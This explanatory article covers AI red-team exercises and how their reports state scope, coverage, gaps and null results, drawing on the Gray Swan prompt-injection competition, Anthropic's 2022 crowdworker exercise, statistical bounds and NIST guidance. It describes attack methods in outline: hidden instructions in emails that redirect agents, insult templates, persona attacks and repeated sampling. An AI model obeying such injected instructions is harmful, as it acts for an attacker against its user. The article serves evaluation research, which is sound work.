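# Stating what an AI red-team exercise did not test

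## Red-team exercises and the reports made from them

An AI red-team exercise is a structured attempt to make an AI system behave harmfully or fail, in order to find its weaknesses. Testers might coax a chatbot into giving instructions for making a poison, or plant text in an email that makes an automated assistant leak its owner's files. Large developers now run such exercises routinely and publish some of the results in a system card (also called a model card), the document they release with a model to describe its testing and safety. Testers have limited time, look for a limited list of harms and have access only to particular versions of a model, so every exercise leaves some languages, products or kinds of harm untested. A coverage statement is the part of a report in which the testers state what they did and did not test.

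The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the colours, and computer-security specialists later borrowed the term for teams that imitate attackers and try to break into a network. AI developers then adopted it, but they agree less about what it means. At a December 2024 meeting of testers and officials held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices yet (CSET, 2025).

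President Biden's executive order on AI, of October 2023, defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with developers. Under the order's definition, dedicated teams look for problems such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) listed the questions this leaves open, among them who besides the developer should take part and how testers should document and report the risks they find. The definition also contains nothing about reporting what the testers left out. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but its wording had already spread, and Majumdar and colleagues used an almost identical working definition later that year.

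### Who does the attacking

A developer's own staff usually test a model first, because they get access to it first. The developer may then bring in outside experts, as OpenAI did when it asked scientists to probe its o1 models on laboratory safety. Other exercises draw on crowds, or on government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Increasingly, the attacker is another AI model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated.

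The choice of attackers affects what gets tested. In the 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers under time pressure kept returning to risk areas (categories of harm such as self-harm or privacy) where a harmful answer was easy to get, so harder areas could go completely untested. Public exercises can also be much narrower than a brief description suggests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a national exercise in late 2024 that had 457 participants and used the name and test scenarios of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The participants red-teamed three language models, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.

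A red-team exercise differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items that a developer runs in the same way on every model. A benchmark is easy to repeat and gives scores that people can compare. In a red-team exercise, the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's last answer. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic warned that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar patterns and still fail against new ones. However, organisers often turn the attacks that worked in an exercise into a benchmark, and the score on that benchmark may be all that most readers see of the exercise.

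### One exercise, from instructions to system card

A competition run by the security company Gray Swan shows how a red-team exercise leads to published reports. It tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent that reads it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Anthropic proposed the competition, and other developers and the UK institute helped to design it. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held it repeatedly since the last quarter of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the first round.

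Every red-team exercise begins when someone decides what to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that internal teams at OpenAI generally set the first priorities, and the company then decides which version of the model testers will get and what instructions they will follow. For GPT-4, OpenAI put the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour near the top; for the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. These decisions determine the scope, which is what the exercise set out to test, as fixed before it began. A CSET guide to red-teaming tools gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank that fears burglars gives them lockpicks, and one that fears con artists gives them personnel files. The team with lockpicks will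 learn little about whether a clerk would open the vault on request.

Gray Swan's scope was 41 scenarios on three deployment surfaces, the routes by which people or programs reach a model. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools such as email or shopping functions, fifteen involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario specified a harmless task for the user, one place where the attacker could hide text, and one harmful action for the attacker to bring about. In one scenario, the agent is sorting email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a critical deadline as read. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, which are part of a model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that surround it in use). This made the filters an exclusion, meaning something deliberately kept outside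 the scope.

The instructions can drop out of the record at this first step, although they affect the results. In a 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real instruction texts, rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, for 22,500 attacks on five target models. They estimate that a typical change in the harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. They conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions behind it. Their numbers support a slightly weaker claim, since the average success rate moved only between 16.1% and 18.3% across the levels of detail, and the attackers were models, not people. But a reader who does not know which harm the testers were told to pursue cannot tell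 whether a low success rate reflects a robust model or narrow instructions, and the same researchers found published reports that mention red-teaming but never describe the instructions.

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 distinct attack attempts against 13 models. They chose their own targets. The coverage of an exercise is what testers actually try, which may be less than its scope. Any part of the scope that they barely tried or never reached is a gap, such as the harder risk areas that hurried crowdworkers passed over. Dziemian and colleagues report that most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, which is fairly even, but they caution that effort varied across scenarios and that a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. Coverage also varied with modality, the kind of input or output a model handles. Three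 of the models could not process images, so they were not tested on the scenarios in which an agent reads a screen.

Grading further limits what the record covers. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken one specified harmful action, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final message hid the attack from the user. An attack that caused only some other damage counted as a failure. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submitted attempts, or 3.2% of all attempts, which is the basis Dziemian and colleagues use for their rates. Both figures are correct, but a report that gave either without its denominator would mislead readers. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance on child safety, similarly notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very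 different from 500 in 10 million.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best in this round. Attackers broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final figures, which exclude four trial scenarios. The other 24 scenarios gave null results, meaning that the tests looked for a harmful behaviour and did not find it. The round also had limitations, which are features of a test that weaken its evidence about what it did cover. For instance, the organisers could evaluate each attack only once per model, and some successful attacks failed when the organisers later reran them on the same models.

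Developers' own exercises lose information at this stage in a different way. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt and response, the category of harm, a severity rating and notes on context. Staff then sort the examples by whether an existing policy covers them and whether they violate it. Everything on that list concerns what a tester did, so unless somebody adds a line for areas the tester didn't reach, there is no record of those areas to include in the internal report.

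After the round, Gray Swan sent each participating laboratory the attack data on that laboratory's models and on models with public weights. Only the British and American government institutes received all the attack data. The public got the paper, the testing software and 95 attacks on a single model. Companies can choose whether to release even that much about their own exercises. Ahmad and colleagues write that developers "might choose to disclose" the scope, assumptions and criteria of their testing.

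The last of these reports is the system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) each cover later rounds of the same competition in a few paragraphs.

| | Dziemian and colleagues | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 card | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| Scenarios | 41, of which 37 in the main results | 28 | No figure |
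| Attacks in the resulting benchmark | 2,679 | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Participants | 464 | No figure | No figure |
| Attempts during the competition | 271,588 | No figure | No figure |
| Safeguards | Off, at the organisers' request | Off for Claude, unknown for rival models | On for Astra |

Anthropic's footnote refers readers to the paper by Dziemian and colleagues for details, but that paper covers the earlier round, which used other scenarios and older models, so the limits it carefully describes are those of a different test. The results in the two cards also measure different things, because Anthropic tested its own model without safeguards and OpenAI tested a version with them. OpenAI reports that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor. These figures are useful for comparing the two models on those attacks,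 but OpenAI does not say in the passage how many scenarios it averaged over.

Anthropic also reports in the Sonnet 5 card a live contest in which people attacked the models directly. It includes a small coverage statement in a footnote, which names two Claude models that were not in the contest because the company had withdrawn them under a US export-control directive. The summaries at the front of such documents have room for much less detail. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reduces its cyber evaluations and its internal and external red-teaming to the judgement that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

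A sentence like that offers assurance, meaning that the tester gives the reader justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. How much confidence is justified depends on what the testers tried. As CSET observes, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. OpenAI, for example, planted tempting but forbidden targets in a set of very hard hacking problems, and Astra never attacked them. The company cautions that the test covered two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

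That caution concerns a test that OpenAI ran and described. Many reports contain only a list of such tests, and a reader can't tell why something is missing from the list. If a card has no entry for requests in Swahili, for example, the testers may have tried them and found nothing worth reporting, they may have withheld the result, or nobody may have thought of Swahili.

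## Scope, coverage and the meaning of a null result

A system card may have no entry for Swahili for any of five reasons, and each means something different for someone who wants to use the model in Swahili.

| State | What happened | What a reader could conclude if told |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, failure found | Testers attacked in Swahili and got a harmful answer | The weakness exists |
| Tested, none found | Testers attacked in Swahili and got no harmful answer | Those attacks failed; anything more depends on who tried, how, and how often |
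| In scope, not reached | The plan included Swahili, but time ran out | Nothing about the model |
| Excluded on purpose | The organisers left Swahili out of the plan | Nothing about the model, though their reason may matter |
| Never thought of | Nobody considered Swahili | Nothing about the model, and some doubt about the rest of the plan |

If a developer found a harmful answer in Swahili but left it out of the report, the state is still "tested, failure found".

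In three of the five states a reader has no evidence about the model, but the remedy is different in each. If time ran out, somebody can run the planned tests later. If the organisers excluded Swahili because the product was for sale only in Japan, the omission matters to a customer in Kenya but not to one in Japan. An area that nobody thought of is harder to address, because testers cannot list it. They can only explain how they drew up their list of risks, so that other people can spot what is missing.

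Kennedy and colleagues use the word "coverage" for a more ambitious goal, a complete view of every harm a system could cause. They relay critics' argument that in-house teams fall short of this because they may know too much about the system, be too alike, or prefer the developer's categories of harm to the ones users would name. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) proposes a way to find some of the missing categories. The red team first samples a wide range of the model's outputs, then studies them to decide what counts as a failure, and then trains a second model to write prompts that provoke it. This can reveal a harm that nobody had listed, if it appears in the sample.

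### 38,961 attacks and none on code

An early exercise at Anthropic shows how far coverage can fall short of scope. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot "behave badly". They suggested a few topics, told the workers to be creative and let them define harm. The scope was therefore almost anything harmful a chatbot might say, and the workers made 38,961 attacks.

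Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 of these. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were much less common. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some of them used a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group, and then changed the letter and the group.

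This exercise is the main source for the finding in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey that crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful output came easily. Ganguli and colleagues explain the templates slightly differently. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by finishing sets quickly. Attempts to get offensive language also seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence, so workers may have tried for insults because they were easy to ask for. Either way, the scope overstated the coverage, because the instructions allowed every kind of harm but workers spent most of their time on a few.

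The rest of the exercise has examples of the other omissions, none of which a reader could have inferred from the number of attacks alone. The models had trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for malicious code, so code was in scope but not reached. They tested the model only as an assistant, which excluded uses such as recommendation systems and auto-complete. Copyright seems never to have come up. They mention that a red-team exercise on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had found copyright harms, which they did not "uncover or consider". Anthropic's staff also broke one of the models by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that Ganguli and colleagues did not find in the crowdworkers' data.

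### Exclusions, gaps and limitations

A topic is out of scope only if the organisers decided to leave it out before the exercise began. If they planned to test it and didn't, it is a gap. Suppose that on the last day a manager notices that nobody has started testing self-harm, removes it from the plan, and writes "out of scope" in the report. Self-harm is still a gap. A reader could take the label to mean that someone had a reason to leave self-harm out, when in fact the organisers thought it worth testing and have no evidence about it.

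The absence of code attacks from Anthropic's exercise is harder to classify. Ganguli and colleagues write that they could have told workers such attacks were possible, but preferred looser instructions to encourage creativity. That choice made code attacks less likely. Their absence is still best described as a gap, since any worker was free to try one, but more time with the same instructions might not have closed it.

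A gap and a limitation are hard to tell apart when testers have tried something only a few times and not well. Suppose a tester with no training in chemistry makes ten attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent and records no failures. Ten attempts cover very little of the area, so it is a gap. The tester also couldn't tell a workable recipe from nonsense, which is a limitation because it weakens the evidence from those ten attempts. A thousand more attempts by the same person would close the gap, but removing the limitation would take an experienced chemist. A similar problem arose in the Anthropic exercise, where workers asked for instructions for bombs and methamphetamine and the researchers did not know whether those workers could judge the answers.

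Some limitations would remain however many attacks testers tried. For example, when three reviewers rated the success of attacks that the workers had already rated themselves, agreement among the four ratings was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The same testing rule can be an exclusion or a limitation, depending on what the reader wants to know. If organisers decide in advance that testers may send only one message per conversation, they have excluded long conversations. The rule is also a limitation for a reader asking about self-harm, because a model may refuse to give self-harm advice at first and give way after some persuasion, which weakens a null result. The report should therefore list the rule under both exclusions and limitations.

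### How instructions shape coverage

Anthropic's loose instructions were one choice among many. In their 2026 paper on instructions, Feffer and colleagues found thirteen dimensions on which instructions varied across the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed. Several concern the text itself, including how narrowly it specifies the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples or defines harm, and what it forbids. Others concern the testers' expertise, role, incentives and time, whether they work simultaneously, the system they attack, the form of their reports and how success is judged. Some instructions are a single sentence and others run to more than 500 words, and some human testers had thirty minutes while others had two weeks. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm may have almost entirely different instructions.

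The five instruction texts in their experiment came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK institute. The three risk domains were autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making ricin. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions and refined them with an automated method. Of the 22,500 attacks on the five target models, 20,812 gave usable responses. Another model scored these from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

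Roughly 17% of attacks succeeded overall. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose by a factor of 1.24 with a change of risk domain and 1.31 with a change of target model. These factors correspond to a rise in the success rate from 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

Some effects are larger than the averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.1% when they named loss of life and 5.3% when they also named ricin. The researchers think that explicit requests for severe harm triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer ones did not. A report that said "we tested for physical harm" could describe any of the three versions. For psychological harm, averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded most often with the most detailed instructions (22.7%, against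 16.0% for the middle level). Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%).

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". If testers find few harms in some domain, that is evidence about their instructions as well as about the model. The experiment supports this. It is also true, almost by definition, that an exercise cannot show the absence of harms its testers were not told to look for. The GLM-5.2 result is better evidence for the first point than the figure of 1.24, because the model and the broad harm stayed the same and only the level of detail changed. The figure of 1.24 may reflect a difference in the models' training, since attacks may succeed less often for physical harm because developers train their models harder against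 it, which the researchers consider plausible.

How the effect of the instructions compares with the effect of the target model also depends on which models are tested. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to break, the typical shift between targets rose from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. The effects of the instructions kept the same directions, but given this larger shift between targets, it would be wrong to conclude that instructions generally matter about as much as the model.

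The researchers state several other limits. They experimentally varied only the risk domain and level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came from the original texts, so the apparent effects of these features may be due to other differences between the texts. The other eight of the thirteen dimensions remain untested. The main experiment used one attacking model, five targets with public weights and one AI judge. Some models ran in compressed form, which may have weakened their refusals. No people acted as attackers, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown.

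The experiment also shows why a count of attempts is a poor measure of coverage. A hundred prompts that could hardly produce harm would still leave a gap in the risk area they were meant to test. The attacking model's initial prompts for provoking harm to people's autonomy included a request to explain climate change, and one of its attempts to provoke psychological harm consisted of the words "mental health". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar problem in test prompts written by people. Of ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not.

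### What 300 trials without a failure can establish

Suppose testers did try sensible prompts in an area and found no failures. Medicine has a standard way to interpret such a result. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication that has not occurred in *n* operations may still have a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

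Let *p* be the true chance of failure on one trial. If the trials are independent random draws from the use of interest, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for *n* above about 30 the bound is close to 3/*n*. For 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%.

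*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The paper also calculates that a model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing no failures on a set of 313. To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest set in the paper has 2,100. For a failure rate of one in a hundred, 299 are enough. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that handles ten million similar requests a day would fail ten thousand times a day.

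These bounds apply only to the kind of use from which the trials came. Suppose that the 300 trials are a random sample of 60% of a product's use, say its use in English, and that nothing is known about the other 40%. The failure rate in the tested part is at most about 1%, but in the rest it could be anything up to 100%. The upper bound for all use is therefore:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 100% = 40.6%

If a test includes no requests in another language, the highest failure rate it leaves open for that language is 100%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and nobody would expect the model to fail on every request. A reader may have good reason to believe the true rate is far lower, for instance because the same safety training affects all languages, but that reason comes from outside the test.

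Increasing the number of clean English trials from 300 to 3,000 lowers the bound only from 40.6% to 40.06%. Adding 100 clean random trials in the untested part to the original 300 would put a bound of about 3% on that part and lower the total to about 1.8%, although the confidence would fall to roughly 90% because both bounds must hold at once. A reader who learns of 3,000 clean trials but not that they were all in English will greatly overestimate how much the test established.

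### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule of three assumes random, independent trials. Red-team attempts are neither random nor independent, so the 1% bound can be too high or too low.

Testers choose attacks they expect to work, while ordinary users are not trying to cause a failure. If 300 serious attacks by skilled people all fail, the failure rate among ordinary requests of the same kind is therefore probably well below 1%, although the formula cannot be used to calculate how far below.

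Attempts also resemble one another. A tester with an idea will try it in many wordings, as the crowdworkers did with their template for insults. Suppose that 300 attempts consist of ten ideas in thirty wordings each, and that the wordings of an idea all succeed or all fail together. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. Real attempts will lie between these extremes, but a reader can't tell where from the number of attempts alone.

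The most serious problem is that a future attacker will not draw requests at random either. Someone who finds the one prompt in ten thousand that works can use it every day and share it with others. Even an attacker with no skill can keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, an attacker who samples 392 responses will get at least one about 98% of the time. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each on a setting that makes its answers highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, though it used a different judge. A run of 300 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 1% per attempt, and that rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

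Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates something only once the researchers have defined the distribution of requests, the conditions of the attack and the criterion for success. The same is true of a success rate of zero. Many red-team exercises aim to produce examples of failures rather than estimate a rate. Such an exercise can be very useful even if it doesn't support any numerical bound. If it finds nothing, an honest report describes who tried what, and for how long, without success.

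The task tested must also match the claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Conversely, a model that misses the planted errors might still be good at helping in the laboratory, so a null result on the easily graded task is only indirect evidence about the dangerous one.

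The meaning of a null result also depends on whether the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no adverse events. In a red-team exercise, a language model often grades the answers. If it catches only half of the harmful ones, 300 trials with no recorded failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2%, twice the bound for a grader that catches them all. For *n* trials with no recorded failure, the bound is 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the share of failures that the grader catches.

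Published results often lack the detail needed for even these corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, one from Anthropic counted tasks with 30 tries each, and the report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 tries. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula as the number of independent trials. A figure of 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures, since one failure in 300 trials is 0.3%, which rounds to zero.

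## What guidance asks testers to state

Software testers have had a standard place to record omissions since the 1980s. IEEE 829, an engineering standard for test documents, gives a test plan one heading for features to be tested and another for features not to be tested, with the reasons. In the report that follows the tests, testers also name any features they did not test sufficiently.

Guidance on AI testing is newer and less uniform. Laws such as the EU AI Act impose some documentation duties, but the main guidance on stating omissions is voluntary. Most of it concerns testing in general, so a red team deciding whether to list its omissions has to work out which parts apply to it.

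### Risks that an organisation will not measure

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or buy AI systems. The chapter *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the framework's recommendations into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and responsibilities, "map" covers working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong, "measure" covers assessing those risks, and "manage" covers acting on them.

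Under MEASURE 1.1, the first item in "measure", the organisation chooses methods for measuring the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. It should also document the risks, or qualities such as privacy and fairness, that "will not – or cannot – be measured".

Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and its staff map ten risks. They test seven, including wrong doses and leaked records. They decide not to test whether the chatbot could help with a cyberattack, because an attacker could easily find a stronger model, or whether it gives bad financial advice, because patients will rarely ask for any. The last risk is that patients will gradually stop consulting doctors, which no test before launch could measure. Under MEASURE 1.1, the staff should record all three untested risks. A new manager could then disagree with the decision about cyberattacks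 or, after launch, look for evidence that patients are consulting doctors less.

NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, gives more detail. Its page on this function, *Measure*, suggests actions for MEASURE 1.1. One is to document the mapped risks that the organisation will not measure and justify leaving them out. Another is to record the metrics it considered but did not use. For example, a red team might have considered grading harmful answers by severity but decided to count only whether each attack succeeded. A reader who knew this would be more alert to the possibility that a low success rate includes a few very harmful answers.

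In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. In action MS-1.1-009, NIST asks organisations to track and document risks that they cannot measure quantitatively and to explain why, such as technical limits or a lack of resources. This wording does not suit red-teaming well, because many exercises produce examples of failures but no usable failure rate. A risk that experts tested for weeks could therefore appear on the same list as one that nobody examined, and a reader could tell them apart only if the organisation's explanations were specific.

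NIST wrote these requests for risk measurement in general, but they also cover red-teaming. The framework allows both qualitative and quantitative methods, and a structured attack can provide either kind of evidence. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations document the testing they have done to find errors and limitations, and gives adversarial testing as an example. Its references for MEASURE 1.1 include the paper by Ganguli and colleagues on Anthropic's crowdworkers.

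However, a red team could follow MEASURE 1.1 fully and still fail to report much of what it did not test. The item applies to risks that the organisation has already mapped, so it does not help with harms that nobody thought of. It also applies when the organisation selects its methods. A record made at that stage can list planned exclusions, but it will not include gaps that arise during testing unless somebody revises it later. NIST describes the whole process as iterative, so revising the record would fit the framework, but MEASURE 1.1 contains no instruction to compare the plan with what testers did.

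MEASURE 1.1 also does not specify who should see the record. An organisation can satisfy its wording by documenting an untested risk in an internal file, without telling its customers. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST asks teams to communicate more broadly about the impacts of their systems, and the Playbook includes questions about what outsiders can learn of a system's limitations, but neither is a request to publish the list of unmeasured risks.

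Two other items in the framework concern the conditions of testing. Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation demonstrates a system's performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, which should lead it to test the product that customers will use. Under MEASURE 2.5, it documents limits on how well the system generalises "beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". For a coverage statement, the conditions of the tests matter more than those of development. If a model was trained on a lot of Swahili text but never tested in Swahili, then on a literal reading Swahili falls within the conditions of development, and the organisation has no reason under MEASURE 2.5 to mention the missing tests.

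All of this guidance is voluntary. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select the categories that suit them. It is also revising the 2023 framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording of MEASURE 1.1 may change.

### Guidance for particular kinds of test

The framework contains little about how to run a test, and CAISI, part of NIST, has begun to address this one kind of test at a time. On 30 January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, companies that deploy them or independent evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

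AI 800-2 is probably still a draft. International advice from July 2026 linked to the initial public draft, and NIST's list of updates in early December included no final version. The draft covers automated benchmarks, not red-teaming. It focuses on what models can do but notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. CAISI acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

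NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with what the person could do using, say, an internet search. An uplift study can show whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A red team might instead try to get past the safeguards that should stop the model from helping, which takes different methods.

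In August 2026 NIST (2026) also announced a more general draft framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, from statistical models to agents. An earlier NIST outline for a proposed standard on AI testing distinguishes kinds of test that are logically impossible for some criteria from characteristics that are "testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice". This distinction would be useful in any coverage statement, because more money or time might make the second kind of test possible. A customer who learns that a developer left out a risk for practical reasons can reasonably ask whether someone will test it later.

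NIST intends the proposed standard to work alongside current and future testing standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. By 2025 these bodies had begun work on a red-teaming specification, numbered 42119-7, in their AI testing series. If it includes a section for omissions, it could give red teams a common way to state what they did not test, as IEEE 829 did for software testers.

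The broadest request to state omissions is in *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. *Best Practice* advises third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. Its advice is not binding and concerns automated evaluations that somebody else has already designed.

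The Network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they run any tests. They should state the scope of the definition and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". One of the Network's examples is measuring a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. An evaluator whose questions covered only physics and biology would have to acknowledge that chemistry was missing. The Network says that a precise definition "bounds the scope of the claims that can be made from the results", and that evaluation reports should refer to what the evaluators were testing for. Since the exclusions are part of the definition, the report should include them too.

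This request is broader than MEASURE 1.1 because an excluded aspect need not be a risk; it could be a language, a kind of task or a kind of user. But it is also less specific, so it wouldn't remind an evaluator who had never thought about languages to consider them. Like NIST's item, it applies before the tests begin, when evaluators know what they have decided to exclude but not what else they will leave untested.

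The Network does warn that evaluators who decide to have a program or a model grade the answers will tend to test what a machine can easily score, and may leave out what they most want to know about. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise similarly drifted towards harms that were easy to ask for. Both omissions result from convenience, so testers may not have chosen them deliberately or written them down.

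### Guidance on what to report

Canada's industry department (ISED) gives advice on evaluation reports in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by members of the Network. Its proposals are for all evaluators, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers, and cover more than automated tests. The post applies to red-teaming because it discusses attempts to get round a model's safeguards, though red-teaming is not its specific subject.

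ISED proposes that evaluators state a test's purpose and the context of use it represents. A test might represent ordinary users asking a question once, or malicious users asking it in hundreds of different ways, and the results of one would be a poor guide to the other. Evaluators should also describe the data, including its languages, and identify the model version and any settings or standing instructions that could affect the results. They should explain where the results may not generalise and disclose any relationship with the developer.

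Most of these are requests to describe what evaluators did. A reader may be able to infer what they left out. If a report lists English, French and Spanish, and the product's website advertises Swahili, the evaluators probably did not test Swahili. This inference works only if the report's list is complete and the reader knows what the product offers. Even then, the reader can't tell why the evaluators left Swahili out. The request to explain where results may not generalise is closer to a request for omissions, and evaluators can meet it after the tests, when they know what they did not get to test.

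ISED also wants almost all evaluations to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which ISED explains as the range to expect if evaluators repeated the test with a different set of similar questions. The interval doesn't cover other kinds of question. If all 100 questions were in English, it applies only to English, so evaluators who report it still need to say what kinds of question were missing.

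Anthropic, which publishes some of the reports at issue, also advises evaluators. *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report evaluations that measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. It also explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The comparison therefore extends only to the harms and situations in that set, and a reader who doesn't know what the set includes can't tell how much "safer" covers.

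Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives more specific advice to researchers who might apply to its $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It advises them to test the deployment surface that their claim is about, so they should not test through the programming interface to measure a risk in a consumer chatbot. They should include audio, images or documents where the risk arises through them, and allow for regional differences in slang, coded terms and crisis services. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simpler ones.

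This advice is voluntary, although grant applicants have an obvious reason to follow it. It concerns evaluations in general and asks for better coverage rather than a list of what is missing. A researcher who followed all of it would have fewer omissions to report, but no grant will pay for every language and modality. A researcher who could afford to test only in English and Spanish would learn from the guidance that this was a weakness, but not that the report should say so. The only limitation the guidance asks researchers to state explicitly is how any simulated users may differ from real ones.

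### Questions for red teams

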